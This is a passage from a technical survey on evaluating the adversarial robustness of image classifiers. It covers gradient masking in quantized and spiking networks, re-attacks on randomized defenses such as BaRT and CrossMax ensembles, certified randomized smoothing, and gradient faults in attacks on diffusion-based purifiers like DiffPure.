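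A transfer check can help detect masking caused by rounding, because an attack on the full-precision copy has an intact gradient. *AERIAL* (2026) ran this check on networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. An 8-bit network had 22.57% accuracy when attacked directly and 22.78% on adversarial examples made with the full-precision version. If the rounding had masked the gradient, the transferred examples should have lowered accuracy clearly more than the direct attack did.

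This result may not carry over to image networks. Also, 8-bit rounding is so fine that it changes a network's behavior very little. Masking is a bigger risk in binarized networks, although Jia and Rinard's exact verification avoids the problem for small binarized networks.

### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up its input over time and sends out a spike when the total passes a threshold, so its output is always 0 or 1. The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold. To train the network, engineers must replace this derivative with a surrogate gradient, which is the derivative of a smooth curve. An attacker who uses a surrogate gradient is doing BPDA, and the strength of the attack depends on the choice of curve.

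Suppose the curve is a sigmoid with sharpness $k$ and a unit's total is 1 below its threshold. The surrogate slope is about 0.21 for $k = 2$ and 0.00045 for $k = 10$, roughly 460 times smaller. A sharper curve is closer to the real step, but its gradient is almost zero for any unit that isn't already close to firing, including units that a larger change to the input could switch. A gentler curve is less accurate but gives those units a larger gradient.

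Evaluators have often attacked a spiking network with the same surrogate its designers used in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and tries a range of surrogates on each image until one succeeds. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a surrogate whose sharpness adapts during the attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) ties the surrogate to the totals inside each unit, so the attacker doesn't need to know which surrogate the designers used. It reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet.

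The training method can also mislead an attacker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studied networks that learn from random feedback signals instead of ordinary backpropagation. Attacks that reused these signals as gradients often failed, so the paper computed gradients on a surrogate network instead. The random signals are not the gradient of the network's loss, so an attack that fails when using them is not evidence of robustness.

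Some researchers think the sparse gradients of spiking networks are a real strength. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that an attacker has less to exploit when the loss responds to only a few input values. It cites stable gradient sizes as evidence against masking. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang et al., 2026) proposes a defense that deliberately makes the gradients sparser, and says this lowers a theoretical limit on what an attack can achieve.

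The argument holds for infinitesimal changes, but a real attack budget allows larger ones, and the one-pixel rounding example was vulnerable at many inputs where its gradient was zero. Stable gradient sizes don't rule out masking either, since the masked network that Tramèr and colleagues studied had larger gradients than an ordinary one. Attacks with several surrogates would be a better test of whether sparsity helps. The 2026 defense also makes its units fire at random, so an evaluator would have to average over that randomness.

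## Re-attacked defenses that rely on randomness

A randomized defense gives the attacker a different gradient on each run, unlike a rounding step, which hides the gradient the same way every time. Re-attacks on randomized defenses usually succeed by collecting more gradients, either over more steps or over more random draws per step. Some also had to repair a faulty gradient or work around another part of the defense, so overcoming the randomness doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy in those cases.

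### Two early cases

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some units in each layer to zero and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step, so one random draw decided the direction of the whole perturbation. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients from ten draws at every step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. They also had to fix a separate numerical fault that made the gradient explode because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero.

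The other defense resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack over more combinations "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. But EOT only needs a fresh sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, even under the strict ten-out-of-ten rule described earlier.

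The attack turned out to need little computation. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues also fooled the model on every image with 200 steps of one draw each, counting any wrong label as a success. An attack with 500 single-draw steps defeated activation pruning.

### Piling up transformations

A later defense, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), adds more randomness by applying a random selection of blurs, crops, color shifts and other changes in random order. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Some of the transformations are non-differentiable, so the designers attacked BaRT with BPDA, using small networks trained to imitate the transformations.

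Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because the original code and weights weren't available. They attacked it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows accuracy under three ways of computing the gradient.

| Gradient through the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly trained stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
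| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

All of these attacks averaged over random draws, so the differences come from the quality of the gradient. Using the trained stand-ins worked less well than pretending the transformations weren't there, the opposite of the result for compression defenses. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that each output pixel of a stand-in could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move part of a 224-pixel image much farther. Errors also build up when the gradient passes through several stand-ins in a row.

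To study the randomness separately, they built a defense from 33 differentiable transformations and used an automatic search to make it as robust as possible. The usual EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette. Their own attack left 6.3%, after three changes:

- **The loss.** The usual attack computes cross-entropy for each draw and averages the results. The new one averages the raw scores over the draws, then takes the best wrong class's lead over the true class.
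- **Skip connections.** The new attack gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which helps perturbations transfer between models.
- **Momentum.** It combines several running averages of past gradients, each with a different memory length.

Momentum with the original loss reduced accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the skip connections without momentum reduced it only to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the losses with the least noisy gradients gave the strongest attacks. The loss may matter because, by the saturation formula from the earlier calculations, cross-entropy scales each draw's gradient by the model's estimated chance of error on that draw. A few draws already close to failing can therefore dominate the average.

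The attack needed more than a thousand steps to level off, so a researcher who stopped at 40 would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of defense kept 29.9% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, so it may be somewhat robust. But PGD training without any randomness gave 45.3%.

### What retraining gives back

Gao and colleagues asked how random a defense must be before an attacker benefits from averaging over draws. When BaRT used only its noise transformations, an attack with 100 steps and one draw per step worked as well as one with 10 steps and ten draws per step. Averaging clearly helped only against strong noise, such as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

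Noise that strong also ruins the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, so designers retrain it on noisy ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, and they prove it for a simple model. Inputs from two classes follow bell curves centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the input's sign. The defense adds a random number centered at 1. Suppose that this number also has a standard deviation of 1 and that the attacker can move an input by 0.5. Their formulas then give these results:

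| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noise improves the result in the last column, which is the usual measure of success because evaluators often leave out images that the model got wrong before the attack. But the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack falls from 69.1% to 60.9%, because the noise turns many fragile correct answers into errors before the attack begins. Retraining and voting recover the lost accuracy and return the defense to its performance before the noise was added.

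Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off on Imagenette with up to six BaRT transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on unaltered images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

### A noisy image and a vote

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defense that combines randomness with an unusual way of voting. The small, constant movements of the human eye inspired the design. The defense shrinks copies of a 32-by-32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges them again, and stacks them with the original into a 12-channel input. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color.

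They also train a simple classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the last layer see a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still see a dog. An average of all the layers would let one wrong but very confident layer decide the answer, so the defense uses a rule called CrossMax:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favorite class has a score of 0.
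2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the largest result wins.

In this invented example, an attacker has fooled only the last of five layers. The first two steps have already been applied.

| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |
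| 5 | −12 | 0 |
| Average | −2.4 | −1.7 |
| Third-highest | 0 | −2 |

The average picks "car" and CrossMax picks "dog", so CrossMax limits the damage from a single layer. But it also discards most of the gradient. The result for "car" depends only on layer 2, so small changes to the other layers' car scores have no effect. If the attacker raises layer 2's score above −1, layer 1 takes third place and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this switching as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as a strength.

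They reported that three such networks combined, without adversarial training, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models. They also concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients, based on tests that removed parts of it. In one test, an ensemble of ten networks kept 22% accuracy with both subtractions in the right order and at most 4% with any other combination. The same result would also occur if the full rule was simply the best at defeating the attack.

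### Taking the defense apart

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-attacked a single network trained with the released code. The table starts with PGD, and each later row adds a change to the attack in the row above. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
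| Computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Tuned steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third attack replaces CrossMax with a plain average, computes adversarial examples on that version, and tests them on the real defense. They fooled the real defense too, so adversarial examples existed within the perturbation budget and CrossMax had kept PGD from finding them. Fooling only the plain version would have proved little, since CrossMax might be what makes the defense robust.

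On CIFAR-10, bypassing CrossMax accounts for 21.4 of the 50.5 points between AutoAttack and the last row. Randomness accounts for about 13 points, including the gain from the long PGD attack, which the researchers think probably belongs there because many steps average out the noise. The remaining 16 points come from a mixture of changes. On CIFAR-100, randomness accounts for 16 points and bypassing CrossMax for 12.4. The split also depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes. Averaging over draws might have gained more if they had tried it before bypassing CrossMax.

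Plots of the loss surface also point to both causes. The full defense's surface was covered in large spikes. Freezing the randomness made it much smoother but left a significant local minimum.

A second attack, based on AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, and using the better of the two attacks on each image reduced it to 10.9%. The researchers used only 100 test images, so these figures could be off by several points, but sampling error can't explain a fall from 61.8%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original evaluation had also done badly on the rebuilt-last-layer test described earlier.

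### Gradients that look right

Part of the defense's appeal was that people could interpret its gradients. Starting from a blank image and following the gradient toward "cat", with no limit on the change, produces cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to humans. The re-evaluation showed that the defense is a counterexample, because its gradients were interpretable but it was barely robust. ME-Net, an earlier defense, also had interpretable gradients and little robustness.

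The loss plots suggest how both can be true. The loss surface, averaged over the randomness, had a stable overall trend with small spikes on top. An attack that can change the image without limit follows the trend over a long distance, while one limited to 8/255 may never get past the spikes.

### A bug in the re-attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its changes from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. The default 20 rounds could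 allow up to 160/255. Fort's example image had a change of 83/255, and the corrected report describes the perturbations as ten times too large.

The researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the table above comes from their corrected version. Their new attack saves the finished images, and a separate program tests them against the original defense. The conclusion still held, but an adversarial example proves a vulnerability only if someone has also checked its distance from the original image.

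Fort still considers the defense meaningfully robust. In a preliminary test with a correctly limited attack, a stronger network that used all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The two corrected attacks together left 13.6% on CIFAR-100, but they were run on a different network. If Fort's result is close to 20%, it is less than half the 46% that the original paper reported for a single network.

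Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea and gave them a short list of labels. Most chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two selected images can't show how common this is, and the re-evaluation found some perturbations interpretable and others not. But if it is common, robust accuracy at 8/255 overstates how often the model makes real mistakes.

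### Stochastic defenses that pass the usual checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Many designers of randomized defenses have nevertheless ruled out masking when none of the signs appeared. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the list misses some cases. They studied parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had tested for the five signs and found none.

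Popovic and colleagues added the noise to adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 4/255, a 50-layer network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD. One version with noise kept 60.6%, but its accuracy fell to 44.5% when the attack averaged 25 draws per step. All 16 noisy networks they tested, including six transformers, beat their noise-free counterparts under ordinary PGD but did worse under PGD with averaging. The comparison slightly favors the noise-free networks, since the averaging attack uses many more gradients.

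The signs of gradient masking probably don't appear in this defense because it masks its gradients only partly. PGD still works fairly well with a noisy gradient, so it beats one-step attacks and does better with a larger budget. The noise also hinders black-box attacks, so they don't outperform PGD. The signs are more useful for detecting a gradient attack that has failed almost completely than one that overestimates accuracy by 16 points.

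Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) included EOT and found it no stronger than PGD. The paper also found that gradient attacks beat the Square Attack, and took this as confirmation that its defense had no masking. The EOT result is good evidence that noise at a single point wasn't the problem, but it provides little evidence about whether the loss is rough from one point to the next.

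Eustratiadis and colleagues tested that possibility on four randomized defenses whose designers had already used EOT. Their attack averages over nearby points as well as random draws. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of parametric noise injection from 31.4% under 100-step PGD to 13.7%. The largest drop among the four, from 58.6% to 37.6%, was for a defense the same researchers had proposed a year earlier.

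### The case for randomness

Despite these failures, randomness can still help in principle. Suppose the right answer for a pixel at 0.50 is "light" and an attacker can change the pixel by at most 0.031. One classifier is wrong below 0.48, and another is wrong above 0.52. Each has an adversarial example, but no single change fools both. If the defender picks one of them at random for each input, even an attacker who knows both classifiers perfectly succeeds only half the time, so the protection doesn't depend on a poor gradient.

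Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, turned this idea into a theorem. They model attack and defense as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. The best attack moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A defender who expects this attack can relabel the strip where those inputs land, but then a different attack is best. If neither side randomizes, no pair of strategies is stable. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved that approximately stable pairs always exist when both sides randomize.

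The theorems don't provide a practical way to find the best mixture. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that some earlier algorithms have to store every past strategy of both players, which is impractical for larger datasets. Pinot and colleagues built a simple mixture and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. An attack designed for such mixtures might lower the 55% figure. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows ImageNet pictures on which AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD failed to fool either of an ensemble's two networks. An attack built for ensembles fooled both networks on those pictures with the same budget of 4/255.

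*DRIFT* tries to prevent this by training four small image filters so that their gradients disagree. The paper argues that a perturbation computed for one filter then rarely works on another. But with only four filters, a white-box attacker can compute every gradient at each step. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A step along their sum still raises all four losses, each half as fast as a step of the same size along that filter's own gradient would. Disagreement between the gradients therefore weakens the attack but doesn't rule out a perturbation that fools all four filters.

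### Limited tries and repeated tries

Randomness also helps a defense when the attacker can send only a limited number of queries. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds noise inside a text classifier. Attacks that averaged over the noise did worse than ordinary ones because they ran out of queries before finding an adversarial example. With ten times as many queries, averaging did lower the classifier's accuracy. Gao and colleagues agree that randomness hinders attackers with few queries, but add that an attacker might work out which transformations the model uses and average over them on their own computer. Random changes to the input can also lower accuracy on inputs that no attacker has altered, as *Dashed Line Defense* points out, while changes only to the output scores can leave every label the same.

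In the two-classifier example, the 50% protection applies only to a single try. An attacker who can resubmit the same altered pixel ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues call this problem the "Nag Factor" and conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can. How much randomness helps therefore depends on whether an attacker can fail and try again without consequence. An attacker may be able to submit a malicious file to a filter all day, but may have few chances to show an altered sign to a car.

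Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three well-known randomized defenses need their randomness, by making each one reuse the same noise. Two were about as robust as before. The robustness of the third, a purifier called DiffPure, fell from 88% to 67% under AutoAttack's step-adjusting PGD. It recovered to 83% when DiffPure alternated between two noise patterns, and fully with three. An attacker could easily average over three patterns, so most of that recovery probably came from the changing gradient disrupting the attack.

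### Certified randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, one of the defenses that kept its robustness, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the majority answer. With enough copies, the answer hardly varies between runs, so the noise only serves to calculate a fixed function. *Stochastic Security* argues that evaluators should judge every randomized defense by its long-run average, and that the usual 10 to 30 draws may be too few to estimate that average.

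For smoothing, that fixed function comes with a proof. If the classifier gives the top answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$ used earlier. A small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. The argument makes no use of gradients or attacks, and masking can't affect it.

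The guarantee is often small. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The evaluator can then be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.23. This radius limits the perturbation's total length. Changing all 3,072 values of a small color image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so the certificate doesn't cover the usual budget. Covering it would take about 27,000 copies that all agreed.

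The proof also holds only if the noise is fresh. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fixed noise resisted PGD about as well as smoothing with fresh noise once it used five or more noisy copies of the image. But an attacker who knows the fixed patterns can search for an image that the defense misclassifies with those patterns, and the certificate no longer rules out such an image.

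## Re-attacked defenses that purify inputs with generative and diffusion models

Purification defenses use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to remove an attacker's changes before classification. The newest ones run a network a hundred times or more per image and add fresh noise during the process. An attacker has to both differentiate through this long computation and average over the randomness, and evaluators have often done one or both incorrectly.

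PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a simpler model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and replaces improbable pixel values with similar but more probable ones. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% with BPDA.

Defense-GAN searches a generator's possible outputs for the image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the defense would fail even if its search were perfect. The real search is imperfect and altered these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%. Much of the remaining accuracy is probably due to the weakness of the attack.

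### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which became the main target of later attacks. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure classifies an image $x$ in three steps:

1. It mixes the image with random noise $z$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$. For CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, which makes the typical noise on a pixel about five times the usual budget of 8/255.
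2. It runs the reverse process, which takes 100 small steps. At each step, the network estimates which direction would make the image more probable. The defense moves the image slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise.
3. It gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise destroys the image's content, so they looked for an intermediate level. The proof doesn't determine how much of the perturbation remains at that level. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This limit is the full length of the perturbation plus other terms, so it would hold even if purification removed none of the perturbation.

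Under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra training data kept 65.24%.

### The adjoint method

The attacker needs the gradient through all 100 steps, but storing every step for ordinary backpropagation took too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and the gradient at that image, then solves a second equation backward through the process, rebuilding each intermediate image along the way.

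The result would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with real steps each rebuilt image differs slightly from the one in the forward pass, so the attacker computes the derivative at the wrong point. The error can grow quickly because purification pulls different inputs toward similar outputs, and running it backward pushes small differences apart. In the two-basin example, every start between 0 and 1 ends near 1, so a backward solver has almost no information from which to recover the start.

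Nie and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional data that follow a bell curve, where the correct answer is known, and the error shrank as they made the steps smaller. But the reverse process is linear for such data, so its derivative is the same at every point. A badly rebuilt value can't affect the gradient in that case, so this test couldn't have exposed the problem.

They also ran the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy under this attack was 85.42%, which they took as direct evidence that masking wasn't affecting their results. But randomness also weakens the Square Attack, as Boytsov and colleagues found on their ensembles.

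Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker uses this shortened process only to compute the gradient, and tests the finished image on the real defense. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient.

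Du and colleagues later ran the adjoint attack on 100 images and averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purified copies of each. The attack lowered the defense's accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. AutoAttack stops at the first error, so part of the original drop to 70.64% may have come from unlucky single runs.

The adjoint method also inflated the results of SODEF, a defense that contains no generative model. SODEF adds a neural ODE to a classifier. A neural ODE is a network that defines a differential equation, which a solver follows from the input to the output. SODEF's designers trained it so that similar inputs settle at the same stable point, much like the two-basin purifier. SODEF kept 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but 49.28% when Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the solver. The underlying classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF, so the defense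 lowered accuracy by more than four points under the better attack, after seeming to raise it by about four.

### Leaving the purifier out of the gradient

BPDA with the identity function avoids the memory problem because the attacker doesn't differentiate through the purifier. Most designers of purification defenses treated it as the strongest available white-box attack. But in Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, about 35 points more than under the surrogate gradient. They found similar gaps on other defenses. ADP, an earlier purifier related to diffusion models, kept 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% under direct gradients. DISCO, a network that predicts a clean value for each pixel, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero under direct gradients.

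BPDA can also hide which parts of a defense are harmful. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses guidance, nudging the image back toward the original input at each step to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared no guidance with two kinds of guidance that measure similarity to the input differently.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with the surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
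| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves accuracy on unaltered images, but attacks with the surrogate gradient show that it removes up to four fifths of the defense's robust accuracy. This is presumably because a purifier that stays close to the input also preserves more of the perturbation. Attacks with BPDA do not reveal this harm.

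### Too few random draws

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure and GDMP with 20-step PGD. Averaging over ten draws per step instead of using one reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%.

Nie and colleagues had also varied the number of draws and found that DiffPure's accuracy stopped falling at five. But they were averaging adjoint gradients, and averaging removes random noise without removing systematic error. A plateau can therefore also mean that the averaged gradient has converged to a wrong direction.

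Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, repeated the gradient estimate 20 times on one image for each number of draws. The estimates varied less as the number of draws rose to about 64, several times the usual 10 to 20. This precision may not matter much in a long attack, where errors partly cancel over the steps. When they attacked DiffPure for up to 100 steps, 128 draws per step lowered its accuracy no further than 10 draws did.

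### Faults in checkpointing code

Checkpointing, the method used in the earlier calculations, recomputes each step from a stored image and in theory gives the exact gradient. Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier implementations and measured the effects of these faults on single test images.

For DiffPure, the most damaging problem was a mismatch in time steps. The diffusion network takes the current time as an input, and a common software library stores that time in a different number format than a programmer would normally use to recompute the steps. Small rounding differences build up, so the backward pass runs the network at slightly wrong times. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, the gradient error grew to 100% of the correct gradient's length.

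Kassis and colleagues interpret the 100% difference to mean that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 141%, so 100% fits better with a faulty gradient close to zero. It's uncertain how many published results the fault affected, and they say only that several earlier implementations probably used this library.

Failing to reuse the same random noise in the backward pass matters much less for DiffPure. Each recomputed step starts from a stored image and adds the noise to the result, so the noise drops out of the derivative. A guided defense can be more sensitive because its guidance may depend on the noise.

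Guidance causes a larger problem. In GDMP, the input affects the output both as the starting image and as the target that each step moves toward, but ordinary checkpointing code follows only the first path. The guidance is also a gradient, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which standard software discards unless the programmer asks for it. Kassis and colleagues found that, with 36 steps, leaving out these terms caused an error more than 10,000 times the length of the gradient they compared it with.

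They also found a mistake in the code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers. The code ran the defense with small steps and saved the images, then computed derivatives as if the steps had been twice as large. This also produced an error about as large as the gradient.

Measurements on one image can show that a fault is serious, but repeating a published attack with corrected code shows how much the fault changes robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues repeated Liu and colleagues' evaluation this way, using the same 20 attack steps and 10 draws per step. They also kept the 20 test runs on each finished image, and counted the attack as successful if the image was misclassified in any run. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%, and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%. The corrected code is the most likely explanation, since these settings stayed the same.

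### Better gradients and stricter scoring

The lowest published figures for DiffPure come from studies that changed both the gradient and the definition of a successful attack. The table shows the gradient and definition used, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A run is one purification followed by one classification. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others.

| Study | Attack | Gradient | The defense must be right in | Accuracy |
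|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, 20 draws | Adjoint | One run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 20 draws | Adjoint | One run | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 20 draws | Surrogate | One run | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Step-adjusting PGD, 20 draws | Exact | One run | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | Step-adjusting PGD, 20 draws | Exact | The average of 50 runs | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 draws | BPDA | A majority of 10 runs | 72.3% |
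| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 draws | Exact | A majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 draws | BPDA | All 10 runs | 32.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 draws | Exact | All 10 runs | 17.2% |

The last four rows show the effect of each change. With a majority vote, replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowers accuracy by 33 points, and requiring all ten runs to be right then lowers it by another 22. In the opposite order, the stricter rule lowers accuracy by 39 points and the exact gradient by another 16. Masking and scoring therefore both contribute to the fall from 72.3% to 17.2%, but the share due to each depends on the order in which the changes are made.

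Under the one-run rule, results from good gradients agree closely. Lee and Kim's surrogate left DiffPure with 46.84% accuracy, Du and colleagues' exact gradient left it with 45.69%, and a shorter attack by Kassis and colleagues on the same kind of classifier left it with 48.05%. Three separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, so the correct gradient probably lowers DiffPure's one-run accuracy to about 45%. The surrogate achieves most of this drop, and in direct comparisons the exact gradient lowered accuracy by a further 4 to 8 points.

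Kassis and colleagues applied the all-ten rule at every attack step, which makes it harsher than it looks. An image could go through 1,000 runs, and a single error in any of them counted as a successful attack. An image that the model misclassifies once in a thousand runs on average would have a 63% chance of failing over 1,000 runs. They measured accuracy on unaltered images with only one run each, so chance errors lowered the score much more for attacked images.

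Chance errors don't seem to explain most of the failures, though. When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of runs per step from 10 to 128, accuracy stayed about the same, at 17.58%. If many images had been failing through rare bad luck, the extra runs should have caught more of them. The result also suggests that about a sixth of the images firmly resist this particular attack.

They also applied the majority rule at every step. An image with a 20% chance of error per run has only a 0.6% chance of losing a vote of ten runs, but a 47% chance of losing at least one of 100 such votes. Chance has less effect on a larger vote, and accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% with 128 runs per vote.

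Du and colleagues avoid this problem by saving each finished image and scoring it separately with fresh noise. They used the same procedure on DiffAttack, an earlier attack that adds extra losses at intermediate purification steps. The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues measured 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50 runs. Loose scoring can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is.

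Correcting the gradient has a much larger effect on MimicDiffusion. This defense generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the input affects the answer only through the guidance, whose gradients earlier code left out. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy. With those gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single error in the 128 runs counted as a failure. A majority vote rarely turns a mostly correct classifier into a mostly wrong one, so the 67-point drop to 25.78% comes mainly from correcting the gradient.

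### Projection, randomness or masking

Researchers disagree about why purification works at all. The original explanation is that it projects an attacked image back onto the set of natural images. For an ideal diffusion model, the chance that purifying $x$ produces the image $u$ is given by

$$\Pr(u \mid x) \propto p(u)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\lVert u - x\rVert_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $p(u)$ measures how common $u$ is among natural images, and the exponential favors images close to the input. An image with an adversarial pattern is rare in nature, so the purifier should almost never produce one. Natural images from different classes are also seldom so similar that a change of 8/255 per pixel could move an input from one to the other.

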